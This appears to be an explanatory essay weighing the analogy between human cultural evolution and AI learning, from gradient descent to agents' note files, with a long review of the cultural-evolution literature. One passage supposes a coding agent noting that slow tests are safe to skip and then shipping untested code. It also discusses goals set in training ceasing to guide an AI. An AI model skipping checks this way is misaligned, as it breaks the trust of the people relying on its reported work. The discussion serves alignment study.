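# Cultural evolution as an analogy for AI learning that outpaces gradient descent

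## What is being compared, and what is the claim?

Cultural evolution is change over time in the knowledge, skills and customs that people learn from one another. It changed what humans can do far faster than genetic evolution did, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect AI systems to repeat the pattern. Developers train these systems with gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) in small steps to reduce its error. In the analogy, gradient descent corresponds to genetic evolution. It slowly produces a system that can learn, and that system then improves faster by other means, such as writing notes and reading them later, than through further changes to its weights. Critics reply that human culture became so powerful because it overcame a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have.

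The comparison had reached business commentary by 2026. In a September article called *Write Things Down*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery ranked the ways humanity has learned. He described biological evolution as the slowest and most permanent. Speech, he wrote, works but loses a lot, like a language model's context window (the limited text the model can consider at once), and writing let learning scale. Thompson saw a crude version of this in Claude Code, a coding agent that the AI company Anthropic launched in early 2025, which keeps notes in text files and reads them back. He was hesitant about the analogy because he thinks people already humanise AI too much, and he does not count note-keeping as real continuous learning. He added that this might not matter, given what writing did for people.

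### The human processes

Genetic evolution changes how common each gene variant is in a population, mainly because some individuals leave more offspring than others. The genomes of living individuals hold the result. One step takes a generation. A parent's death does little to disrupt this process because the children already carry the parent's genes, but those genes don't contain anything the parent learned.

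Within-lifetime learning changes the connections in one brain, and the result is stored only there. Its steps are short, as when a child touches a hot stove and learns from the burn in under a second. When the learner dies, everything they learned is lost except what they passed on.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope roughly estimates how much faster cultural evolution is than genetic evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a predicted moment when an AI's capabilities suddenly generalise widely but its alignment with what its makers want does not.) Pope assumes two brain updates per second and a generation of 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of genetic evolution. He also assumes that culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, which leaves culture ahead by a factor of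 roughly 100,000. Every input is an assumption, and the calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this underrates the brain, which is probably the better learner. Even if the figure is a hundred times too high, culture is still about a thousand times faster.

Cultural transmission changes what the next learner starts from. The result is stored in other people's brains and, since the invention of writing, on clay, paper and disks. Transmission has no fixed step length, since someone can copy a knot in a minute while a craft may take years of apprenticeship. When people die, only what nobody had learned from them or written down is lost. Pope compares this to giving the next generation better training data. Culture is called cumulative when each generation improves on what it received, so that the results exceed anything one person could invent.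 On this account, culture depends on within-lifetime learning, because people make discoveries with their brains and transmission preserves some of those discoveries after they die.

### The AI processes

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, using gradient descent to correct the weights after each batch. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts at tasks and change its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages store what the model learns in its weights. A pretraining step on a large cluster takes something like seconds, but a reinforcement-learning step has to wait for the model to finish its rollouts (complete attempts at a task), which can take hours for a long task. Ending a conversation doesn't change the weights, but, as Pope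 concedes, developers train each new model from scratch instead of starting from the old model's weights.

Once training is over, the weights normally stay fixed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that a deployed model does not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense, and that most architectures have no editable long-term memory. Thompson encountered this limitation in August 2026 while planning a home server. Claude Fable 5, whose training data ended in January, kept advising him to wait for memory-chip prices to fall, although they had since risen much further.

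Models can nonetheless improve at a task while reading about it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, called this in-context learning. A user puts an instruction or a few worked examples into the context window, and the model handles the next case better, with no change to its weights. In one experiment, models had to remove random symbols from a word. Performance rose with the number of examples in the prompt, and more steeply for larger models. The improvement exists only in the network's temporary activity as it processes the text, and a step of learning can be as short as one added example. Some of this may not count as learning, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* mentions the interpretation that the model is completing a pattern.

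The GPT-3 paper calls in-context learning the "inner loop" of a process whose outer loop is training. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how people and neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, points out that the two loops can differ a great deal. The inner loop may have a different learning rate, a different way of updating, and different built-in biases about which answers to try. The analogy with human evolution depends on this possibility, because it requires a learner that works differently from the process that made it. The review also discusses a case in which the inner loop generalised well on a problem presented in context, but that problem was already familiar from training. Some of what looks like fast learning inside the context window may therefore be the result of slow learning during training.

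Note-taking and prompt search also change text that outlasts the context window. In note-taking, a system writes down lessons during a task for itself or another system to read in later tasks. Each lesson is one step, and the notes stay in ordinary files until someone edits or deletes them. Prompt search is an automated procedure that proposes new instructions for a model, tests them, and keeps the ones that work better. A step of prompt search takes more computation because each proposal needs rollouts to test it. Prompt search selects instructions by a measured score, whereas a system that takes notes usually relies on its own judgement of what is worth keeping.

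### A coding agent and its notes

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a web service. The agent changes the code and runs the tests, but they fail. It undoes the change in case that caused the failure, then tries again. After half an hour it finds that the tests need Redis, a database program, running on the same machine. It starts Redis, the tests pass, and the session ends.

At that point, everything in the context window that nobody saved is lost: the conversation, the files the agent read, the wrong guesses, and the discovery about Redis. Anthropic's engineers wrote in a blog post, covered in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The next session has the same weights and would waste the same half hour.

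Now suppose that before finishing, the agent writes one line in a file saying that the API tests require a local Redis instance. In the next session, the agent reads the file and starts Redis before beginning work. The weights are identical in both sessions, so the improvement comes entirely from that line of text.

Products already work this way. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code uses this fact about Redis as an example of something a user might ask the agent to remember. The agent also saves notes unprompted about the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work on the project, and where to find outside information. It skips whatever it could work out again from the code. An index file points to the individual notes, and its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, load at the start of every conversation. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts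 after a set period but not the notes, so a lesson can remain available after the transcript of the session it came from is gone.

The notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent does not get them, although a team can share a separate file of instructions that people write. The model reads both the notes and the instructions as context and is not guaranteed to follow them. In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming" to a related product, Claude Managed Agents, but only as a research preview (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). Agents review recent work and pick out memories worth storing for future tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026).

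### The claim in four premises

In general terms, the argument from human culture to AI runs as follows.

1. A slow outer process builds a learner.
2. The learner learns faster than the process that built it.
3. The learner's lessons begin to outlive it.
4. From then on, improvement runs at the learner's pace.

The list combines points from both sides of the debate. The idea that a slow process builds a faster learner, whose gains then outrun those of the slow process, comes from Pope's summary of the argument he goes on to attack. The point that lessons outlive the learner comes from his own explanation of what happened to humans. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), puts little weight on culture and mentions it only as something sceptics bring up in reply to him.

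The coding agent fits the first premise, since training produced a model that can read a warning and act on it. Whether it fits the second, that text learning is faster than gradient descent, depends on whether speed is measured in trials or in seconds. The agent needed few trials, since it learned about Redis for good from one bad half hour, but it was slow in seconds, because gradient descent can take hundreds of small steps in that time. Human brains learn faster than genetic evolution by both measures, so the ambiguity arises only for AI, and anyone who writes that text learning is "faster" should specify which measure they mean.

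The notes file satisfies the third premise almost literally, but most of the difficulty is in the fourth. For improvement to run at the learner's pace, the lessons have to build on one another, which unrelated warnings would not do. The outer process also has to be too slow to matter. Pope observes that evolution changed the human brain's architecture very little while culture took off. AI developers, by contrast, keep training new models, each with far more computation than the last.

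### Three conclusions that need different evidence

People draw at least three conclusions from the comparison, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that learning stored in text takes fewer trials than learning stored in weights. Researchers can test this directly with one model and one set of tasks. In one condition, gradient descent changes the weights, and in the other, a procedure rewrites the notes or the prompt. They then count the rollouts each method needs to reach the same score. This test would not show the highest score either method could eventually reach.

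A much larger claim is that total capability will jump. Soares expects that some team's AI will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, without specific training for its most impressive feats. He notes that humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and that with machines they now far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. This forecast would need support from broad measures of capability over time. It would also need some reason to think that AI systems have a reserve of unused learning like the one culture released in humans, which Pope denies they have. A low trial count is not enough, because if notes only help the agent avoid repeating mistakes, its ability levels off at whatever the fixed weights allow.

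Soares also uses the human case to argue for the remaining conclusion, that goals set in training will stop guiding the AI's behaviour. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that individuals leave behind by reproducing and by helping relatives. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served that end. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents this argument alongside the opposite one, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities do.

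Soares's argument about goals does not depend on notes, so the version that does needs its own evidence. For example, the coding agent might once have written, under a deadline, that the slow tests are safe to skip, and every later session would read that line. Training may have made the model careful, and its weights have not changed, but the agent might still ship untested code. That would be a failure of goals without a jump in capability. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to observe agents with long accumulated notes in situations where the notes and the training favor different actions.

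Thompson accepts that writing things down drove much of the past year's progress in AI, but he rejects any suggestion that agents have volition or motives of their own. His position shows that a person can hold the first view without the second.

### Two ways to line up the processes

The premises don't specify which AI process corresponds to which human one. People who expect AI to repeat the human pattern match gradient descent to genetic evolution. Pope thinks it is more informative to compare training to learning within a lifetime, because brains, like networks in training, adjust continuously to error and reward.

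| AI process | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' choice of architecture and training method | No clear counterpart | Genetic evolution |
| Gradient descent on the weights | Genetic evolution | Within-lifetime learning |
| In-context learning | Within-lifetime learning | Short-term memory and thought |
| Notes that later sessions read | Culture | A person's notebook, or culture if others read it |
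| Text that earlier people and models wrote, used as training data | Part of the environment that selects | Culture |

If training is like evolution, AI systems are only now acquiring a culture, in the form of notes, but if it is like a lifetime, they have had one from the start, because they learned from human writing. Some views fall between these two comparisons. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive thinks that language models start as blank slates in ways that people do not, and that in-context learning is somewhere between the kinds of human learning.

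## Why does human culture change faster than genes?

The analogy depends on human culture having changed faster than genes, whether gradient descent is compared to evolution or to a lifetime of learning. Several differences between learning from people and inheriting genes help explain why culture changed faster.

The simplest reason is that people can pass on knowledge to more people, and at more times, than they can pass on genes. Genes go from parents to their own children, once, at conception. Knowledge can also go from an aunt to her nephew, between friends, or from a child to a grandparent, on any day of their lives. Suppose one person in a thousand carries a gene variant that gives its carriers 5% more surviving children. The odds of carrying it rise by about 5% each generation, so the variant needs around 140 generations, or 2,800 years at 20 years per generation, to reach half the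 population. If instead one person in a thousand knows a better way to knot a net, and everyone who knows it teaches one new person a year, half the population knows it after nine years.

People also tend to have some idea of what they are trying to fix. Mutations arise regardless of what would help the organism, but someone who reshapes a fishhook has usually just lost a fish. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, calls this guided variation and gives it, along with the extra routes of transmission, as the reason to expect culture to change faster.

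People also choose whom to copy. Someone learning to fish can imitate whoever catches the most, and one expert can have more imitators in a season than a parent has children. Natural selection removes a bad gene variant only as its carriers die or leave fewer children, whereas people can abandon a bad technique during their own lifetimes.

Finally, human culture is cumulative, which is rare in other species. Many animals learn from one another. Young rats pick up food preferences from other rats, for example, and many songbirds have local dialects. But with few exceptions, animals pass on only behaviour that an individual could have learned alone.

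Culture does not always change quickly. Perreault notes that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Galápagos finches change measurably from one year to the next. Cultural change can be slow because groups punish people who break with custom and many people prefer to do what everyone else does.

### The information limit on selection

Genetic evolution also faces a limit on how much information selection can add to a genome in one generation. Suppose births double a population each generation and half the young die before breeding. Whether a newborn survives to breed is then a yes-or-no question with roughly equal odds, and the answer to such a question carries about one bit of information. On this assumption, the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that selection can add at most about one bit per generation.

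The chapter "Why have Sex?" in the physicist David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) is about how sexual reproduction changes the limit. In his model, a genome is a string of G positions, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives to breed. If new variation comes from mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. In that case, a child inherits its whole genome from one parent, so helpful mutations that arise in two different family lines can't combine in one descendant.

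Recombination, the mixing of both parents' genes in each child, removes that obstacle and raises the gain to the order of √G. If every position starts out random, average fitness is G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2 across individuals. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Recombination among the survivors then spreads out their children's fitness again, so selection can repeat the gain. With 100 million positions, the standard deviation is 5,000, and the first round of selection adds about 4,000 good positions to the average.

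That result needs selection to push in the same direction for many generations, a population that starts with plenty of variation, and effects that add up. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calls the last assumption absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. MacKay, however, required only that many small changes combine roughly linearly near the current genome, which is weaker than strict additivity. Worden also objects that MacKay never properly defines the information he counts. Worden's own limit, which he first derived in 1995, applies to information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. With or without sex, it is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per couple, or one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight.

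Interactions between genes can stop evolution much earlier. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a standard model in which a population evolves by mutation until no single change to the genome would help. In a genome of 5 million sites with no interactions, about three quarters of the sites change before evolution stops. If every site interacts with every other, evolution stops after about 17 changes, and the rest of the genome is still the random sequence it started with. Real genomes fall somewhere between the two.

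For humans, MacKay's rate and Worden's differ by a factor of up to about 10,000, but culture looks faster than selection at either rate. Peck and Waxman's figures put an average English book at about 600 kilobytes, or 5 million bits. Selection would need 100 million years to accumulate that much at one bit per 20-year generation, and 10,000 years at 10,000 bits per generation. A person can read the book in a week. This comparison overstates culture's advantage, because English is repetitive, readers forget most of what they read, and one bit in a genome might change how a whole brain grows. But even if only a thousandth of the book is useful and remembered, selection at MacKay's rate, the higher of the two, would need half a generation, or 10 years, to accumulate as much.

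### Why cheap copying is not enough

Fast transmission helps only if what people transmit is useful. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that copying can spread through a population without raising its average fitness, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

He imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose environment is always in one of two states. Each state has a matching behaviour. An animal with baseline fitness w gains b if its behaviour matches the environment and loses b if it doesn't. In each generation there is a probability u that something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely. Some snerdwumps work out the right behaviour for themselves, which uses up a fraction c of the benefit, so their fitness is w + b(1 − c). Others copy a random member of the previous generation at no cost. If p is the share of copiers, a copier's fitness is

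w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

This falls as p rises. When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who checked the environment a generation ago. Once they are common, they mostly copy other copiers, and the information gets older each time it is copied.

Suppose w = b = 1, the chance of disturbance is 10%, and learning individually reduces fitness by half the benefit. An individual learner then has a fitness of 1.5 and the first copier has 1.9. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than individual learners, which happens when eight out of nine animals copy. Everyone's fitness is then 1.5, the same as before anyone copied, because outdated behaviour lowers copiers' fitness by as much as individual learning would have.

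Human culture plainly did more than this, so the model must leave something out. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that copying raises average fitness when it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. People who can copy others can limit their own experiments to when experimenting is easy. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a learner who copies first and works the problem out alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

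With Rogers's numbers, average fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.975 if every snerdwump is a critical learner and can tell, with no loss of fitness, whether a behaviour works. Every generation then ends up with the right behaviour, so the next generation copies a wrong one only if a disturbance has flipped the environment, which has a probability of 5%. Only the animals that copy a wrong behaviour lose fitness by learning individually. A simulation in *The evolution of social learning* also reproduces the paradox and then a learning strategy that escapes it.

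Copied behavior is hard to test when its results are slow to appear. Someone who copies a way of knotting nets finds out within a day whether the knots hold, but someone who copies a remedy for a slow disease may never find out whether it works, and is then no better off than Rogers's copiers, who copy without checking. Even so, bad habits can sometimes become rarer because the people who have them die sooner. Deffner and McElreath found that dividing a population into age classes does not resolve Rogers's paradox by itself, but that adaptation can reach much higher levels when people with bad habits are more likely to die.

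Boyd and Richerson's other solution is to copy and then improve. Snerdwumps can't do this because they have only two behaviours. But if a technique can get better by degrees, a learner can start from a parent's version, refine it slightly, and pass on a better version than they received, so average fitness can keep rising. This works only if the improvements are larger than the losses from copying.

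### Population size and the Tasmanian losses

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model of that balance to explain why people in Tasmania seemed to have lost useful skills. In the model, N people differ in some skill, such as making bone tools, and all of them try to copy the best person. Most do worse than the person they copy, typically by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. The results also scatter by an amount β, and a few lucky or inventive copiers end up better than the person they copied. Those few become the next generation's models. The average skill then changes each generation by

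−α + β(ε + ln N),

where ε is a constant, about 0.577. The first term is the loss from poor copying. The second grows with population because the best of many attempts is likely to beat the best of a few.

Setting the change in skill to zero gives the critical population size, N* = e^(α/β − ε). Skill declines in any smaller population. The table sets β to 1 and compares a pool of 4,000 learners with one of 800.

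| Skill | α | Critical population | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 800 learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to copy | 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Harder | 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| Hardest | 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

Each extra unit of α multiplies the critical population by about 2.7. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while simple ones keep improving. Henrich found that if children learn partly from their parents instead of from the most skilled person, skills improve and decline more slowly, but the critical population stays the same.

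Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and old people, assumes that men and women practised different crafts, and gets about 800 learners for any one skill. The Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres away had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for an easier skill.

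Critics have attacked both the evidence and the model. Some archaeologists think that the Tasmanians gave up these things for good reasons, since grease may keep out the cold better than clothing, and seals may be better food than fish. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar animals, had fishing nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and bone tools. Their population was also larger, and they had regular contact with groups to the north. Another archaeologist suggested that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals, so the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that his argument doesn't depend on fishing, and that it would be just as puzzling if they had never fished.

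In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen objects that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies and how selectively people copy. Henrich's distribution of skill has a long upper tail, so going from 800 to 4,000 learners raises the expected best performance by about 1.25 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for a normal distribution. Henrich got the same pattern with a second distribution, but it has a similar tail, so this wasn't a demanding test.

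Later critics went further and argued that population size does not explain the archaeological changes, in Tasmania or elsewhere. Defenders cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups keep complex skills better. These do isolate the effect of group size, but only in small groups and over short periods. The mechanism looks plausible to me<br>

even though the history of one island can't establish it.

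### Measured rates of change

Perreault tested directly whether culture changes faster by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The artefact rates came from the archaeological literature and included changes in the length of projectile points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. Both sets of rates are measured in darwins. A rate in darwins is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a later and an earlier average size, divided by the time between them in millions of years.

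Measured rates of change are higher over short intervals, so comparing simple averages would mislead. A trait that grows and then shrinks back shows rapid change from year to year but almost none over a century. Perreault found this pattern in both artefacts and animals, so he fitted a line to each set of data and compared the two at equal intervals. The lines meet at about one month, when both kinds of trait typically change by 1%. Over a year, animals change by about 1.5% and artefacts by 2.2%. Over a thousand years, animals change by 6% and artefacts by 42%.

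That makes culture nearly six times faster over a millennium. Pope's rough factor of 100,000 is far larger, but it counts learning steps instead of changes in size. However, many of the animals breed much faster than people do. When Perreault measured change per generation, using 20 years for humans, culture was faster over every interval, by a factor in the tens according to his fitted coefficients. He concludes that culture lets a long-lived species change as quickly as a short-lived one.

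Rates of change in artefacts measure changes in size, which may have little to do with usefulness. A pipe stem, for example, can get thinner because of fashion. When hunters replace spears with bows, the most important change doesn't appear in the data, because there is no single dimension to track from one to the other. Perreault also included only places where the same population seemed to have stayed, since archaeologists often can't distinguish rapid cultural change from the arrival of new people. He thinks this leaves out some of the fastest cases. He also doubts how far the results extend to institutions or social norms.

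In *The pace of modern culture* (2020), Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues seemed to contradict Perreault by reporting that modern cultural artefacts and animal populations change at nearly the same pace. Leroi told Inside Science that the team had no data on computers or phones, which he expected would have changed the result. Perreault objected that the animals had generations of about a year, and that the comparison should be with a species that breeds as slowly as humans do. Both results can be true if culture changes about as fast as a population of fast-breeding animals.

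*Is there a typical rate of cultural evolution?* (2024), by Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer, studies how institutions change, using nine measures of social complexity in 23 regions. They aligned the regions' histories in time and found that all nine measures contribute almost equally to one main trend. Their data include no comparable biological measurements, so the study can't measure how much faster institutions change than genes.

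### Copying or reasoning?

Researchers still disagree about whether culture improves mainly through copying or through individual reasoning. Henrich emphasizes copying. He argues that people soon make the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, and that the remaining ones are too hard for most people to work out. After that, in his view, progress comes mainly from lucky errors and occasional experiments that others copy. The copying doesn't have to be exact, and in his model nobody reproduces a skill perfectly.

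*Beyond social learning* (2021), by Manvir Singh and colleagues, argues that the emphasis on social learning has distracted researchers from the other mechanisms that shape culture. Guided variation is an obvious candidate, since a person who understands why a net tears will try better repairs than one who changes knots at random.

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the role of understanding in improving technology. Volunteers in a chain moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each person saw settings that the previous person had used. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of them did not improve. The wheels didn't improve any faster when people could pass on their theories, because the theories were mostly too simple and narrowed what the next person tried. François Osiurak and colleagues then partly replicated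 the experiment and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel. They concluded that technical reasoning matters for improving technology. Building a kayak is much harder than either experiment's task, and a blind change is much more likely to do harm.

In Henrich's equation, α becomes negative if reasoning lets the typical learner do better than the person they copied, and skill then improves even in a tiny population. Henrich accepts that this can happen with simple skills. If it were also common with difficult skills, the number of people who learn from one another would matter much less than his account of Tasmania requires.

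## Is gradient descent more like genetic evolution or like a lifetime of learning?

The history of human culture suggests a coming speed-up in AI only if gradient descent corresponds to genetic evolution, which is slow, rather than to a lifetime of learning.

### Buckman's argument for evolution

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, starts with the differences between training and human learning. A network has separate phases for training and use, while a person doesn't. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but fine-tuning (further gradient descent on a narrower task) needs a large dataset. Fine-tuning on one skill can also ruin performance on another (catastrophic forgetting), whereas human skills fade gradually.

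Buckman thinks researchers are comparing the wrong things, both those who take these differences as proof that neural networks are inadequate and those who dismiss them. In his view, pretraining compresses a mass of human text into weights, much as evolution compressed ancestral experience into DNA over billions of years. Learning in the human sense happens later, when the finished model reads its context and changes its behaviour within seconds.

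Neural networks look inefficient partly because comparisons with human learning leave out evolution. A toddler can recognise dogs after seeing two of them, while a network needs thousands of pictures, but the toddler inherited a visual system from a long line of ancestors who had to recognise animals to survive. A fair comparison would count their experience too.

Buckman raises two objections to his own analogy. Large language models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a session knows far more than a newborn. One reader replied that designers use so many weights because dense layers suit the hardware, and that the "real" model inside is probably much smaller. Even if that is right, it answers only the first objection, because a smaller parameter count wouldn't change how much the model knows at the start of a session.

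### Two equations side by side

Buckman also claims that, with a handful of assumptions, evolution turns into gradient descent in the limit. The biologist Russell Lande published the standard equation for this in 1979. Chevin (2012), in *Genetic Constraints on Adaptation to a Changing Environment*, uses it in this form:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Gradient descent follows this rule:

Δθ = −η ∇L(θ)

In Lande's equation, z̄ is a list of a population's average traits, such as beak length and beak depth, and Δz̄ is how much they change in one generation. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, roughly the average number of offspring. The gradient ∇ ln W̄ is how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each trait's average. G is a table of heritable variation, with diagonal entries for how much each trait varies and the other entries for how much each pair of traits varies together.

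In the second equation, θ is the list of weights, L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the developers set. The equation has a minus sign because training lowers error, whereas selection raises fitness.

Both G and η turn a slope into a step, but G can also change the step's direction. Suppose beak length and depth each have a heritable variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8. If selection favours longer beaks with a slope of 0.1 and does not act on depth directly, average length rises by 0.1 in a generation and average depth rises by 0.08. If selection favours longer and shallower beaks, with slopes of 0.1 and −0.1, each trait moves by only 0.02, because few birds have beaks that are both long and shallow. Gradient descent with η = 1 would move each by the full 0.1.

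*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) fits Lande's equation and gradient descent into one formula, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is the slope, M rescales it, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is the population's covariance matrix, and in plain gradient descent it is a constant. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, estimates a separate scale for each weight from past gradients and adds momentum. That brings it closer to Lande's equation than plain gradient descent is, although its scales ignore correlations between weights.

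Many other processes also fit the formula, which is a problem for Buckman. Frank says it covers Bayesian updating and most other learning algorithms, and describes it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. A brain that adjusts its connections to reduce error would fit too. Fitting the formula therefore doesn't show whether training is closer to evolution or to a lifetime of learning.

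### When selection follows the gradient, and what it costs

Small mutations change organisms in random directions, and mutations that increase fitness survive slightly more often. Changes that don't affect fitness cancel out on average, so selection moves the population up the fitness gradient.

In real populations this holds only under certain conditions. *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* (Barton and Turelli, 1987) assumes a large population that mates at random, with selection weak compared with recombination. In a small population, chance also moves the averages, with variance proportional to G divided by the effective population size. A genotype's fitness must also not depend on how common other genotypes are. In a forest where each tree grows taller to escape its neighbours' shade, selection favours height at every step, yet the trees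 end up growing more wood for the same light.

Chevin also assumes that traits follow a bell curve and that G stays constant. *Understanding the Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix* (Arnold, Bürger and colleagues, 2008) reports that selection, mutation and chance all alter G, although field studies often find some of its features remarkably stable. Barton and Turelli suspected that a crude approximation might be the best anyone could do in general.

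The two processes also find their gradients differently, which the equations don't show. Training uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error and can calculate a separate slope for every weight from a single example. In evolution, each organism's life gives only one outcome, its number of surviving offspring, for all its genes together.

The difference grows with the number of things to adjust. Suppose a network has a billion weights, and we nudge them all slightly in a random direction, try the opposite nudge, and keep whichever works better. On average, only about one forty-thousandth of the nudge's length lies along the gradient. Backpropagation finds the gradient's direction with one forward and one backward pass through the network. A breeding population does better than random search because it tests many variants at once and, as in MacKay's model,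 recombination brings good ones together. But it still gets nothing like a separate correction for each gene. Buckman accepts this, and calls backpropagation a vastly more efficient way to calculate the same update. That is a large concession for his analogy, because the human pattern depends on the outer process being slow.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because a long rollout may end in a single score, much as a life ends in a number of offspring. But backpropagation still turns that score into a separate change for every weight.

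### What fits in a genome

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argued that the genome corresponds to the code, much smaller than a set of weights, that developers write to set up and train a network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) In his analogy, running that code corresponds to a lifetime of learning, the trained network corresponds to an adult, and engineers do the job of evolution.

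Byrnes's main argument is about how much information the genome can store. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) notes that the human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each base is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the whole genome holds about 800 megabytes. Byrnes compares this with the more than 100 trillion synapses in the neocortex. He later added a correction that the number of synapses doesn't measure information, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store none. But he still thinks that almost all human knowledge must come from learning, even on very conservative assumptions.

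GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times the size of the human genome. Unlike genes, a language model's weights store particular facts, such as the capital of France.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) agrees that the brain's wiring is far too complex for the genome to spell out, so evolution has to compress it through what he calls a genomic bottleneck. But he argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome and doesn't come from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which lets them learn very quickly. This gives Buckman some support, because it makes evolution more like pretraining than Byrnes allows.

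But the compression itself has no counterpart in ordinary training. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev et al., 2024) modelled evolution as an outer loop and learning as an inner one, and let only a little information pass between them. This limit pushed networks toward simple circuits that they could reuse and adapt when the environment changed.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares networks learning a series of tasks with and without a smaller "genome" network that generates their connections. Without the genome network, the most recently added parts had irregular connections that were hard to compress, probably because those parts had trained for the least time. With it, the connections stayed regular no matter how recently each part had joined. The same thing happened on a second kind of task. These results show that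 a bottleneck can keep connections regular, but they come from small networks on artificial problems, so they don't show how much of human intelligence a bottleneck explains.

DNA couldn't store an adult's knowledge, so evolution had to produce something that learns. Gradient descent can store knowledge directly in the model, which leaves the model less to gain from learning during use. Byrnes saw this as a reason to doubt that training would produce a good learner at all. Developers would also have to solve the same problem twice, once for the training algorithm and once for the learner inside the model. He expected them to keep the training algorithm running while the system was in use.

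This part of his argument has held up less well. He granted that GPT-3 could work some things out for itself, but not that it could expand its knowledge open-endedly, if only because its context window was finite. Language models have since come closer to combining vast knowledge in fixed weights with a fair ability to learn from what they read, which he thought unlikely. This may be partly because predicting text rewards both. A novel's characters appear in no other book, so a model can predict the later chapters well only by using what it read in the earlier ones.

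How far to agree with Byrnes depends partly on how much of the human mind is innate. Answering a question from CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he said that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He contrasted this with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think learning within a lifetime matters less, and placed Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky closer to their view. If Pinker's side is right, evolution built much of the adult mind itself, and comparing evolution to training makes more sense, though the storage limit still applies.

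### Selective breeding as a third option

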